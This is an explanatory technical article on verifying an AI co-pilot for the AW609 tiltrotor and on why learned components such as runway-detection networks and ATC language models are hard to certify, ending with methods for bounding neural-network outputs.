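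The translator first collects every variable in the rules. Soar programmers use short symbols for the current state and its parts, so the translator expands these into full names and merges duplicates. For a variable whose values are words, such as the flight mode, it lists all the words that appear in the program. It then sets the initial values and creates a cycle in which the model evaluates the rules' conditions in a "start" phase and applies the selected rule in a "run" phase. The translator turns each rule's conditions into a guard, which must be true before the change in the rule's second half can happen.

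When several guards are true, the model takes the first in the list. The translator therefore puts operators with a priority before the rest. It distinguishes only these two ranks, although Soar lets programmers express finer preferences, so a program that relied on them could behave differently from its translation.

Some of the difficulty comes from Soar itself. In an earlier project with a different model checker, Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues had concluded in *Verification of Decision Procedures Modeled in Intelligent Agents* that cognitive architectures had constructs too complex for rigorous analysis. For example, Soar programmers do not declare whether a variable is a whole number, a real number or a word, so the translator in the later study has to infer this from how the rules use the variable. When it gave the air brake variable the wrong type, nuXmv proved every property,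 including those that should have failed.

The wrong type probably left the model with no complete runs, so every property held vacuously. The researchers became suspicious because some proofs finished immediately. Engineers can guard against vacuous proofs by also running the checker on a plainly false property, such as that the throttle never moves, and confirming that the proof fails.

### Fifty queries and a model of the aircraft

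The team put 50 queries to nuXmv. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report how many steps of execution they took:

| Scenario | Queries | Fewest steps | Most steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable sensor | 24 | 6 | 67 |
| Aborted landing | 26 | 44 | 140 |

The co-pilot's rules react to inputs such as altitude and sensor error, so the model also needed a description of which inputs could occur. The team took this description, which they call an input template, from the simulated AW609. It relates throttle to altitude, for example, and contains the thresholds at which a sensor counts as in error.

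They also ran the checks without the template, so that the inputs could take any values in any order. The checker then returned counterexamples that included these two:

- The throttle reached its maximum and the altitude stayed at zero.
- The sensors were in error but returned to normal before the co-pilot had diagnosed the fault.

A healthy AW609 does not sit on the ground at full throttle, so leaving out that case is reasonable as long as the specification assumes that the engines work. Leaving out the sensor error that clears up is harder to justify. GPS errors between tall buildings can come and go within seconds as the aircraft moves, and a co-pilot might have to handle a series of them. If short errors are harmless, the requirement could cover only errors that last at least a certain time. The model could then keep the short errors, and the proof would show that they do no damage.

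### Nine findings

Formal verification and simulation together turned up nine errors.

| Type | Number | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the co-pilot | 5 | No rule for the pilot's "agree" or "disagree"; no rule for the pilot's choice after an aborted landing; no reset of the "abort landing" setting afterwards; a gap in the throttle conditions; no check that a replacement sensor is reliable |
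| Translation | 2 | Real numbers declared as whole numbers; an internal Soar variable translated unnecessarily |
| Co-pilot's requirements | 1 | Misplaced parentheses in the choice of the recommended sensor |
| Pilot's "requirements" | 1 | The choice of landing site came one step after the options were ready |

The Soar program had no rule for the pilot's answer because the Java program was handling it. The simulation could still work, but a proof about the Soar program would have left out the decision at the centre of the scenario.

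One throttle condition covered values below 0.9 and another covered values above it, but neither covered exactly 0.9. As a result, the throttle could exceed 1.0, its maximum. Tests at 0.8 and 0.95 would not have revealed the gap.

The missing check on the replacement sensor affects the argument about the team, because the AGREE analysis assumes that the co-pilot makes this check. With three sensors, the co-pilot can choose a bad replacement only when all three disagree. Two sensors that agree count as reliable, so when the active sensor is unreliable, the other two are either both reliable or both unreliable. If all three disagree, the co-pilot would ask the pilot to approve a change from one unsupported position to another, when it should report that it has no reliable position. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a closer mapping between the team model and the program as the remedy, but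 do not report adding the check.

The team also found a timing fault. The Java program needed time to act on a command, so the co-pilot would detect no change and issue the command again. The programmers fixed this by storing a copy of each command until it took effect.

### What the formulas proved

To complete the argument, the researchers had to show that the Soar program keeps the co-pilot's contract. They translated the contract about changing sensors into a formula for nuXmv, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues print. With shorter names it is:

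(*replacement* = none) until (*agree* and *some sensor is over its error limit*)

They describe this as checking that the co-pilot does not change sensors until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. They say the check captures the intent of the contract but is not a perfect match, which understates the mismatch.

In temporal logic, "*p* until *q*" normally means that *q* is true at some step and *p* is true at every step before it. On a flight where no sensor fails, the pilot has nothing to agree to, so *q* is never true and the formula is violated, even though the co-pilot correctly left the sensors alone. The formula also doesn't constrain what happens after the first step at which *q* is true.

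| What happens | Contract in AGREE | Formula in nuXmv |
|---|---|---|
| No sensor fails, and the co-pilot changes nothing | Satisfied | Violated |
| A sensor fails, the pilot keeps disagreeing, and the co-pilot changes nothing | Satisfied | Violated |
| The pilot agrees, and the co-pilot changes to a sensor it did not recommend | Violated | Satisfied |
| After one agreed change, the co-pilot changes again without asking | Violated | Satisfied |

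nuXmv nevertheless proved the formula. If the model has any complete runs, each of them must therefore contain a sensor failure to which the pilot agrees. An input template that always makes a sensor fail, with a pilot who always consents in the end, would have this effect. The proof would then say nothing about flights on which the pilot objects throughout, and the pilot's right to object was the reason for the requirement.

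A weaker form of "until", which is also true if *p* holds forever, would correct the verdicts on the two flights where the co-pilot rightly changes nothing. To catch a later change without consent, engineers could write one formula for each sensor. For GPS it would be:

always ( *active* = GPS → next ( *active* = GPS or *agree* ) )

Here "agree" means that the pilot agrees GPS is unreliable. The formula applies at every step and is true on flights without failures, but it allows the co-pilot to switch to the wrong replacement sensor. Ruling that out would require the Soar program to keep track of which sensor it had recommended, which it did not do.

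Bhattacharyya and colleagues explain that this happened partly because one group designed the Soar program while the team model was still being developed, so the two had different interfaces. AGREE also uses past-time logic, whereas nuXmv properties describe future states and cannot easily refer to a variable's previous value. The researchers recommend building the program from the team model's interface and requirements, and keeping the program and model consistent.

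The formulas the researchers used for unusual situations are weaker still. They follow the pattern "eventually (next *p* → *q*)". In the researchers' example, *p* is that a counter for the change to lidar is at most 5, and *q* is that lidar is the sensor to use. The researchers presumably meant that the co-pilot should change to lidar within five steps.

Suppose the co-pilot never changes to lidar and the counter reaches 6. At that step *p* is false, so one step earlier "next *p*" was false and the whole "if … then" statement was true. The formula only requires the statement to be true once. It is therefore satisfied by the very delay that it seems meant to forbid. It fails only if the counter never passes 5 and the co-pilot never uses lidar. This formula would express the deadline:

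always ( *counter* > 5 → *sensor to use* = lidar )

The reachability formulas are, by contrast, too strong. Linear temporal logic cannot express that a state is merely possible. The researchers wrote "eventually *q*", where *q* is, for example, an altitude above 10,000, and nuXmv treats this as a claim about every run. If the checker proved it, every flight in the model climbs above 10,000. Together with the result for "until", this suggests that the template nearly fixed the course of the flight, which would leave the model checker little to explore.

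Other queries were sound. One checked that the throttle never exceeds 1.0. Another checked that whenever the GPS error exceeds its limit, the co-pilot eventually marks a sensor as unreliable. The second query covers every GPS error in the model but sets no deadline. Bhattacharyya and colleagues print only examples of the 50 queries, and some of the others may be stronger.

The proofs also cover only the Soar rules. In the landing scenario, they can show that the co-pilot offers a route and waits for the pilot's answer. The quality of the route depends on the Java program, which the model checker did not examine.

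### Two sensors that are wrong together

Even if the program matched the contract perfectly, the word "reliable" would still be a problem. In the model, a sensor is reliable if it agrees with at least one other, and the imagined co-pilot's selection rule uses the same test.

Suppose the limit is 100 metres and the aircraft is navigating by lidar, which is correct. The GPS position is 400 metres off. Many navigation systems use GPS to correct the slow drift of the inertial unit, so the inertial position is also 400 metres off. GPS and the inertial unit now agree, and both count as reliable. The co-pilot reports that lidar is unreliable and recommends one of the others. The pilot accepts the recommendation, and the aircraft starts navigating by the wrong position.

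All nine team properties hold throughout. The three that forbid having only one reliable sensor guarantee the mistake, because they imply that when only one sensor is correct, it always counts as unreliable. AGREE could prove them easily because if sensor 1 is close to sensor 2, then sensor 2 is close to sensor 1.

Small disagreements can also add up. If the sensors put the aircraft at 0, 90 and 180 metres along a street, each reading is within 100 metres of another, so all three count as reliable even though the outer two are 180 metres apart.

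The justification for this rule is that two sensors rarely fail together. If each failed independently in one hour out of 10,000, two would fail together in about three of every 100 million hours, and they would also have to be wrong by about the same amount in the same direction. The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which they would not be if the sensors shared a correction or a map. In the study's scenario, GPS is wrong and the other two sensors are right, so the issue does not arise. To cover the other cases, safety engineers would have to look for common causes of sensor failure, which neither proof addresses.

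### The pilot who does not answer

The 2021 model assumed that the pilot always answers. The project later dropped this assumption, using AMASE, a tool that adds faults to an AGREE model. Davis, the project's leader at Collins Aerospace, gives a delayed answer as an example of the faults the project analysed in *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*. *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports the analysis of a missing answer in detail.

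They treated silence as a fault of the pilot component, in the same way that an engineer would model a broken sensor. With this fault switched on, two team properties failed. The property that the pilot answers alerts failed trivially. The property that restricts when an unreliable sensor may be active failed too, and AMASE returned a counterexample with two steps:

| | Step 0 | Step 1 |
|---|---|---|
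| Active sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Co-pilot's assessment of it | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Size of its error | Level 1 | Level 2 |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |

At step 0 the co-pilot was already recommending sensor 2. The pilot neither agreed nor disagreed, so the contract kept sensor 1 active while its error grew. Two steps are too few to distinguish a pilot who answers late from one who never answers. A complete analysis would also need to cover an answer that arrives after the situation has changed.

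If the pilot does not respond within five seconds, the later co-pilot switches to a reliable sensor by itself. This reverses the earlier rule, under which silence had the same effect as disagreement. Ganeriwala and colleagues tested the automatic switch in the simulator but do not report a proof that it restores the failed property. As they describe it, the switch happens only when the error is in the most serious range, called the safety range. The errors in the counterexample are at levels 1 and 2, below that range, so the automatic switch would apparently not have prevented it.

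The automatic change also makes it more dangerous for two sensors to be wrong together. In the example with lidar, the aircraft went off course because the pilot agreed to a bad recommendation. If the error is large enough, the later co-pilot would follow its own recommendation when the pilot doesn't answer within five seconds. A pilot could lose the only correct sensor while still checking the position against the view outside. Which response to silence is safer depends on how often the co-pilot's assessment is wrong and how often pilots fail to answer, and the project measured neither.

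### A warning threshold learned from the pilot

Pilots may differ in how early they want to hear about a sensor that is beginning to drift. According to Davis, the project's other extension added a function that learns the pilot's preferred threshold for an early warning, and the team then proved each requirement again for the resulting system.

A learned threshold is a single number, and this makes the proof easy. Let *e* be the size of the disagreement between the sensors and *θ* the learned threshold. The co-pilot warns the pilot when *e* ≥ *θ*. Suppose that a fixed rule keeps *θ* between a lower limit *L* and an upper limit *U*, whatever the pilot's answers have taught the software. Then two statements are true for every value that it could learn:

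- If *e* < *L*, the co-pilot does not warn, because *e* < *L* ≤ *θ*.
- If *e* ≥ *U*, the co-pilot warns, because *e* ≥ *U* ≥ *θ*.

Neither statement depends on how the learning works or how well it went. A model checker can also avoid that dependence by treating *θ* as an unknown constant between *L* and *U*. Alternatively, engineers can let the software learn, freeze the value and prove the requirements for that value alone. Bhattacharyya, Eskridge and colleagues had proposed something similar for rules, which the software would learn on the ground and engineers would verify before the co-pilot used them in flight. Davis does not say whether the team's proofs covered every possible threshold or one learned value. If they covered only one value, engineers would have to repeat them whenever it changed.

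Ganeriwala and colleagues describe a somewhat more complex design. The co-pilot never warns when the error is in the normal range and always warns when it is in the safety range. At the two levels in between, 1 and 2, it learns whether to warn for each of the three sensors separately. These six yes-or-no choices give 64 possible learning outcomes, few enough to check one by one.

This small increase in freedom allows the co-pilot to stop warning as an error grows, which is impossible with a single threshold because every error above it triggers a warning. Ganeriwala and colleagues list pilot preferences under which the co-pilot should warn about GPS at level 1 but not at level 2. A pilot who hears that warning stop could conclude that the GPS had recovered, when its error had grown. A requirement that a larger error never produces less warning would exclude this behaviour. It allows three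 of the four combinations for each sensor, so 27 of the 64 results would pass.

The co-pilot learned from rewards. In each trial, the simulator introduced a random error and the co-pilot decided whether to warn. It received +1 if its decision matched a scripted pilot's preference and −1 if it did not. Ganeriwala and colleagues conclude that the co-pilot successfully learned the preferences, but parts of their account are hard to reconcile. The scripted pilot wanted warnings only from level 2 upwards, and the list of preferences has no warnings for the inertial unit at either level. Yet they report a score of 0.95 for warning about small inertial unit errors, which they interpret as confidence that the pilot wants those warnings.

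The fixed limits would keep such a mistake from silencing a warning in the safety range, but they cannot show that the co-pilot learned what the pilot wanted. The team model does not represent the learning, only the exchange of alerts and answers that the learning uses. A pilot might also reject a correct warning just to clear the screen during a busy approach, and the co-pilot would treat the rejection as a reason to warn less often in future.

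Learned functions do not allow the same kind of proof, because there are far too many cases to list and usually no simple limits that would guarantee a correct answer. Even a program that labels black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels as "runway" or "no runway" has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10³⁰, and training could in principle produce any assignment of answers to them. A fixed rule that always gives the right answer for the important images would remove the difficulty, but anyone who could write that rule would not need to train the program. By contrast, engineers could write down the safe limits for the warning threshold before any learning began. In April 2025, two years after the project ended, *Challenges, Research, and Opportunities for Human–Machine Teaming in Aviation* (Graydon, Holbrook and colleagues, 2025) still listed ways of assuring that machine-learning components are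 correct and harmless among the research that NASA needs.

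## Why a component learned from data escapes the conventional method

Unlike the learned warning threshold, a network that finds a runway in a picture has no simple limits that engineers could fix in advance. People often compress the difficulty into one claim, that neural networks cannot be certified like other software. The claim is really the end of an argument, and some of its steps are weaker than others:

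1. Conventional verification depends on requirements that engineers refine step by step down to code.
2. Developers use a learned component where nobody knows how to do this refinement.
3. The component's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts, trace to no requirement.
4. Tests can cover all of its code and reveal little about its behaviour.
5. The usual evidence is therefore missing.

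The aviation industry accepted much of this in April 2021, when SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (AIR6988), a 61-page "statement of concerns" written jointly with the European standards body EUROCAE. AIR6988 assessed whether the existing development standards were compatible with machine learning. It concluded that the traditional methods are not sufficient on their own, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer's *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Its concerns included gaps in training data, unintended behaviour, and the uncertainty that a learned component passes on to the conventional systems around it.

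The program that loads the weights and multiplies them is conventional software, and DO-178C still applies to it.

### Does safety depend on refined requirements?

The first premise describes the existing procedure accurately, but a critic could reply that the procedure never showed software to be reliable enough for aircraft. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argued that good development practice supports only modest claims about reliability. Their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), paraphrased the position of DO-178C's predecessor as being that nobody can prove the very low failure probability required, so some other, insufficient method will do. If that paraphrase is fair, it seems odd to hold a learned component to the same method.

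The best evidence for the conventional method is the long service record of conventional flight software. But that record is evidence only about similar products, and Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between programs. A neural network differs from earlier flight software in exactly the steps that the method examines, so the record provides little evidence about neural networks.

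### Tasks that nobody can specify

Alves and colleagues suggest that developers use machine learning mainly because they cannot effectively write the desired behaviour as explainable logic. Goodloe gives the example of a program that classifies pictures of birds. Its developers may have gigabytes of sample pictures, but he asks what would count as a specification of a hummingbird.

The imagined co-pilot's sensor selection does not have this problem because its inputs are positions, so a requirement about sensor readings more than 0.3 nautical miles apart directly describes those inputs.

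For the runway network, a requirement that a tool could prove would have the form

for every *x* in *D*, *φ*(*x*, *f*(*x*))

where *x* is an image, *D* is the set of images in the operational design domain, *f* is the network and *φ* says whether its answer is right. Part of this is easier than it looks. If engineers know where the aircraft was when the camera took a picture, and surveyors have measured the runway, geometry gives the place in the picture where each corner should appear. The engineers can then mark the network's answer right or wrong.

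An image is a grid of brightness values, and no known formula defines which grids a camera could record on a daylight approach, or which of those show a runway rather than a taxiway. Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020) point out in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems* that proofs for cars and aircraft usually assume the software already has the positions of the relevant objects, when obtaining them from the camera is the difficult part. So engineers can check the runway requirement one recorded flight at a time, but they cannot refine it into instructions for a programmer.

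The radio is harder still, because the correct interpretation of a clearance depends partly on what the controller meant, which developers cannot survey as they can a runway. Controllers sometimes misspeak. The meaning of "descend and maintain four thousand" also depends on which aircraft the controller was addressing and whether a later transmission changed the instruction. Standard phraseology helps, because developers can specify that the output must contain a call sign, an action and a value, and can forbid impossible combinations. But these rules do not specify how to get from a noisy recording to the right call sign and value.

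The second premise fails for some learned components, though. Goodloe mentions fuel management, where a network might replace a conventional program because it needs less computing power, and collision avoidance, which engineers already know how to build by conventional means. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that Collins Aerospace developed a small network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a slower algorithm. In such cases, engineers can run the old algorithm to find out what the network's output should have been.

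If the original is a table, the engineers may even be able to check every entry. A table with five inputs of 100 possible values each has ten billion entries, and a computer that compares a million a second would finish in under three hours. The weights would still trace to no requirement, but this would matter much less once the engineers had compared every answer with the correct one. The argument therefore applies to tasks such as perception, but not to every neural network.

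### Language models on the radio

Recent experiments show that a model's measured accuracy depends heavily on the definition of a correct answer. If a model transcribes "descend and maintain four thousand" as "descend and maintain five thousand", it gets four of the five words right, but an aircraft following the transcript would go to the wrong altitude.

*Safety-Oriented Evaluation of Language Understanding Systems for Air Traffic Control* (2026) scored language models by the consequences of their errors and by whether the complete structured answer was correct. All the models did much worse than conventional averages suggested. Errors were concentrated in runway identifiers and restrictions on movement, even when the model had chosen the right type of action. When the input came through speech recognition under realistic voice conditions, performance worsened by a further order of magnitude.

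A language model could also check whether the pilot has repeated an instruction correctly. *SCOPE* (2026) reports that one did this quickly and with high accuracy on a partly synthetic set of conversations. Synthetic errors are useful because the experimenters know where they are, but the detection rate for them may not apply to errors that real pilots make.

*Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (Ghazanfari, Casanova et al., 2026) tested nine models in the role of controller. The tests varied the instructions given to each model and whether it continued from its own earlier replies or from the correct ones. The pilot's replies came from a fixed transcript, so a bad instruction from the model could not change what the pilot said and lead to further errors, as it might in flight.

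Unlike these experiments, Merlin's test flight over Rhode Island put a language model in a cockpit with a pilot, but one flight with a mock controller cannot establish an error rate. Even so, the speech results suggest that having the pilot confirm each altitude is an essential protection.

### Requirements for data instead of code

Conventional software also contains numbers that are not specified by any requirement, such as those Embraer's engineers tuned in their take-off control law. But a control law usually has few of them, and an engineer can explain what each one does. A neural network may have millions, and if it marks a wet taxiway as the runway, nobody can identify which weight is wrong.

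A more promising substitute is to trace requirements to the training data. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe European guidance under which developers set requirements for the completeness, accuracy and labelling of their data, and document every step from the raw data to the delivered network. For the runway network, developers might require 200 pictures of wet runways at dusk. If the network later failed on wet tarmac, engineers could check whether it had trained on enough such pictures. They could also find conditions missing from the data before anyone flew with the network.

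This recovers part of what traceability provides, but the number of conditions grows quickly. Ten factors, such as light, rain and runway surface, with five values each give almost ten million combinations. Someone also has to identify the factors. Even complete data requirements constrain only what goes into training, so two networks trained on the same pictures from different starting weights can give identical answers on all of them but disagree on a new one.

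### One picture covers all the code

How a neural network runs helps explain the fourth premise. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. In a common design, it outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The program repeats the same few lines of code for every neuron.

A single picture therefore runs every line of the code. Among thousands of neurons, some sums will almost certainly be positive and others negative, so the code's only decision takes both outcomes. Because that decision contains only one condition, this also achieves MC/DC. A photograph of a cow would achieve the same coverage as one of a runway. A 2019 workshop panel, summarised by Humphrey, Shrobe and colleagues in *Panel Summaries and Notes*, concluded that such a test provides almost no evidence of whether a network classifies its inputs correctly.

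Researchers have tried to adapt test coverage to neural networks by requiring tests to activate every neuron at least once, instead of executing every line of code. Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. Counting combinations of active neurons would be more demanding, but 1,000 neurons that are each on or off have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to test. Two pictures that produce the same combination may also require different answers.

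Knowing the correct result is another difficulty in testing a learned component. Programmers call the source of correct results a test oracle. For sensor selection, the oracle is the high-level requirement. For the runway network, it might be a survey and an accurate record of the aircraft's position, and for the speech model, it is usually a person who listens to the audio.

### How much flying would be enough?

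Suppose engineers count the component's failures instead of trying to explain it. If its failure rate per hour, *λ*, is constant and one hour does not affect the next, the chance of *n* hours without a failure is e^(−*λn*). This chance falls to 5% when *λn* = ln 20, or about 3. After *n* hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on *λ* is therefore about 3/*n* per hour.

For a bound of one in a billion, *n* has to be about three billion hours. That would take one aircraft some 340,000 years of continuous flight, or a fleet of 1,000 about 340 years. The target is still reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that even at this rate, 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from one critical system, and an aircraft has many.

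The calculation has several assumptions:

- The software stays the same, and so does its failure rate.
- Failures occur independently.
- The test flights have the same mix of weather, airports and traffic as later service.
- Somebody notices every failure.
- There are no failures. With one, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7.

The independence of tests is particularly doubtful when the tests are pictures from a camera. At 30 pictures a second, a three-minute approach supplies 5,400 pictures, but they are closer to one independent test than to 5,400. If wet tarmac at dusk causes the network to make one error, it will probably cause errors in many pictures in a row.

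The records also need to distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied software that decides whether a self-driving car must intervene. They found that a log that counts both kinds of failure together can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to be cautious. For the runway network, rejecting a real runway may require a second approach, but accepting a taxiway as a runway could kill people.

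Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined two ways to shorten the tests. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement in reliability. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fault was fixed to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet an aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first, leaving those that rarely cause failures.

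The other way is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli thought this impractical for flight control, which processes around ten inputs a second and tends to use all the computing power available. By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but they warned that the trustworthiness of the simulation and the oracle then limits the claim. A simulator solves the oracle problem for the network because it records the runway's exact position, which engineers can compare with the network's output. But the images are synthetic, so the engineers also have to show that the network treats them like images from a real camera.

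### What earlier evidence can contribute

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, worked out how much a justified prior opinion of a system helps in assessing it. They considered a self-driving car whose makers aimed for a fatal accident rate one-hundredth that of human drivers. The assessor has some prior confidence *θ* that the car meets this goal, and wants to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human.

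To be cautious, the calculation puts all the remaining probability on a car just worse than a human driver, which would be the hardest unsafe car to detect. If *ε* is the goal and *p* is the human rate, then after *n* miles without a fatality the odds that the car is safe enough are approximately

*θ*/(1 − *θ*) × e^((*p* − *ε*)*n*)

Confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1. An assessor with 90% prior confidence starts at 9 to 1, so the test only has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. If the assessor starts with 10% confidence, the test has to multiply them by 171.

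| Starting point | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| No use of prior evidence, with the 3/*n* rule | 275 million |
| 90% confident that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% confident that the car meets the goal | 476 million |

The same formula helps less in aviation because the target failure rate is so low. For a claim of one failure in a billion hours, with a design goal 100 times better and 90% prior confidence, the test would still need about 755 million hours, or 86,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. At 95% prior confidence, it would need none, since the assessor already has the confidence required. In practice, nearly all the assurance has to come from the prior evidence.

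This is why missing specifications and traceability matter. For conventional software, design reviews and proofs can justify some of the prior confidence. Zhao and colleagues note that machine learning rules out most established methods, and they suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify. Evidence from past projects builds confidence only slowly. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an assessor who started from ignorance should put its chance of succeeding again at 11 in 12. Success here means that the product achieved the very low failure rate, and it takes many years of service to find out whether it did.

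Testing can verify more modest targets. Verifying a bound of one failure in 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 hours of testing, which 34 aircraft flying continuously could complete in a year. Littlewood and Strigini deny proposing a fixed numerical limit on what testing can verify, because what is feasible depends on the system and the budget. An independent check could relax a learned component's own target to such a level. But engineers would need evidence that the check does not fail in the same conditions as the component, and Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot demonstrate such independence at very low failure rates.

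### Four gaps that need different evidence

"The network is unverified" can mean several things, and evidence that settles one of them may leave the others untouched.

| Gap | In the runway network | In the speech model |
|---|---|---|
| Missing specification | No definition of a runway in terms of pixels | No definition of a clearance in terms of sound |
| Generalisation beyond the data | It fails at an airport absent from the training pictures | It fails on an unfamiliar accent |
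| Sensitivity to small changes | A faint change in brightness moves the runway | A little static changes the altitude |
| Unintended behaviour | It relies on approach lights instead of the runway | It fills in the altitude that controllers usually give there |

A missing specification would remain a problem even if the network never made a mistake, because nobody could state in advance what it had to do for every image.

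*Generalisation* is how well the component handles inputs that are within its domain but were not in its training data. Developers usually set some pictures aside for a final test. If they have pictures from 50 airports and choose the test pictures at random, most or all of the airports will appear in both training and test. A score of 99% would then be little evidence of how the component would perform at a 51st airport. It would be better to keep all the pictures from some airports for the test, although this would still cover only the kinds of airport in the collection.

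*Sensitivity* has an exact definition. A network *N* is locally robust at an image *x₀* if *N*(*x*) = *N*(*x₀*) for every image *x* within a distance *δ* of *x₀*. Goodloe thinks researchers study this property so much partly because they can state so few others precisely. Engineers can try to prove that a network is robust, but a robust network can still give wrong answers. For example, a network that outputs "no runway" for every image is perfectly robust.

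Sensitivity to small changes in input isn't always a fault. The sensor selection rule can change its answer when a distance moves from 0.30 to 0.31 nautical miles, as required. But when the input is a picture, nobody can specify exactly where the answer should change.

A network can give correct answers in tests and still have *unintended behaviour*. One that relies on approach lights could pass every test at airports that have them, including airports it had never encountered, and small changes to the pictures might not affect it, but it would go wrong at a runway whose lights had failed. Reviewers of conventional software look for code that serves no requirement, but a network has no separate lines of code for recognising lights. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA uses "unintended behaviour" more narrowly, to mean what a model outputs when its input lies outside the operational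 design domain, such as a runway position that the daylight network reports at night.

If a developer proves that the network is robust around 10,000 test pictures, that is good evidence about its sensitivity at those pictures. Somebody still has to test the network at new airports and with the approach lights off.

### When learning continues in service

All of this evidence concerns one fixed set of weights. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed while in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the first approvals will be for fixed models.

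A component that learns in flight breaks the assumption that the software flying the aircraft is the same software that was tested. Fulton and colleagues point out that if the safety case is purely statistical, even a slight modification requires complete recertification. More experience should improve the component, but an update could also introduce a new kind of failure.

Zhao and colleagues calculated how much testing an updated car needs, given the assessor's confidence that the update is no worse than the old version. In their example, the old version has driven the 69 million miles it needed. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, no more testing is needed. With 99% confidence, the new version needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, and with 80% confidence, about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original requirement because the assessor's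 strong prior evidence was about the old version, and a 20% doubt about the update weakens that evidence.

If each aircraft learned separately, the fleet's flight hours would also no longer provide evidence about a single program. A thousand identical aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulate three million hours with the same software. Once their weights diverge, each version has at most 3,000 hours, and under the 3/*n* rule a failure-free year would support a bound of only one failure in 1,000 hours. Developers can avoid this by recording data in flight, retraining on the ground and releasing one new version to the whole fleet. They would still have to justify each release, but every aircraft's hours would count as evidence about the same version.

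## Proving properties of a neural network

A neural network with fixed weights is an exact mathematical function, even if nobody can explain how it works. Engineers can therefore prove properties of the network, provided they can state them mathematically. These properties usually take the form "for every input *x* in a set *X*, the output *N*(*x*) lies in a permitted set *Y*". For a network that advises on avoiding collisions, *X* might contain every situation in which another aircraft is close and directly ahead, and *Y* every output except "clear of conflict".

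Verification tools look for an exception, meaning an input in *X* whose output lies outside *Y*. If a tool finds one, anyone can confirm it by running the network once on that input. Showing that no exception exists is harder, because *X* usually contains too many inputs to test one by one.

### Bounds on the output

A network with two inputs is enough to show the main methods. Both inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, lie between 0 and 1, and the network computes:

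*h₁* = max(0, *x₁* − *x₂*)

*h₂* = max(0, *x₂* − *x₁*)

*y* = *h₁* + *h₂*

The function max(0, *z*) is called a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit. Here *y* is the distance between *x₁* and *x₂*, so it can't exceed 1. A tool has to prove this bound from the formulas.

With *interval bounds*, the tool replaces each number with a range. The difference *x₁* − *x₂* lies between −1 and 1, so *h₁* and *h₂* each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the ranges shows that *y* is at most 2. This bound is correct but too weak, because it allows *h₁* and *h₂* to be 1 at the same time. They cannot be, since *h₁* is positive only when *x₁* is larger, and *h₂* only when *x₂* is larger.

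*Linear bounds* preserve some of this connection. Suppose a neuron's input *z* lies between *l* and *u*, with *l* negative and *u* positive. The graph of max(0, *z*) bends at zero, and a straight line joining its two ends lies on or above it:

max(0, *z*) ≤ *u*(*z* − *l*)/(*u* − *l*)

In the example, *l* is −1 and *u* is 1, so *h₁* ≤ (*x₁* − *x₂* + 1)/2 and *h₂* ≤ (*x₂* − *x₁* + 1)/2. When the tool adds these, the inputs cancel, giving *y* ≤ 1 as required. To bound a neuron from below, the tool can use any line *αz* with *α* between 0 and 1, and it can adjust *α* for each neuron to make the final bound as tight as possible.

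Linear bounds can still be too loose. Suppose the requirement is *y* ≤ *x₁* + *x₂*, which is true because the difference between two non-negative numbers never exceeds their sum. The linear bounds give only *y* ≤ 1, but the requirement means *y* must be 0 when both inputs are 0. From these bounds alone, the tool can't determine whether the requirement is false or the bounds are too loose.

### Splitting into cases

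The tool can settle the question by splitting the problem at the bend:

- If *x₁* ≥ *x₂*, then *h₂* is 0 and *y* = *x₁* − *x₂*.
- If *x₁* < *x₂*, then *h₁* is 0 and *y* = *x₂* − *x₁*.

In each case, the network reduces to a linear formula, and *y* is at most 1 and at most *x₁* + *x₂*. This proves both requirements.

The tool can also split the inputs. If it cuts each input's range in half, it gets four smaller squares, and interval bounds alone prove *y* ≤ 1 in each. This works well for a handful of inputs but badly for a picture of 100 by 100 pixels, where halving every range just once would give 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ pieces.

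Leading tools use a procedure called branch and bound. They compute bounds, split the problem only where the bounds are inconclusive, and repeat this for each part.

A method is *sound* if every property it reports as proved is true. It is *complete* if, given enough time, it always either proves a property or finds a counterexample.

| Method | *y* ≤ 1 | *y* ≤ *x₁* + *x₂* | Sound? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
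| Interval bounds | No answer | No answer | Yes | No |
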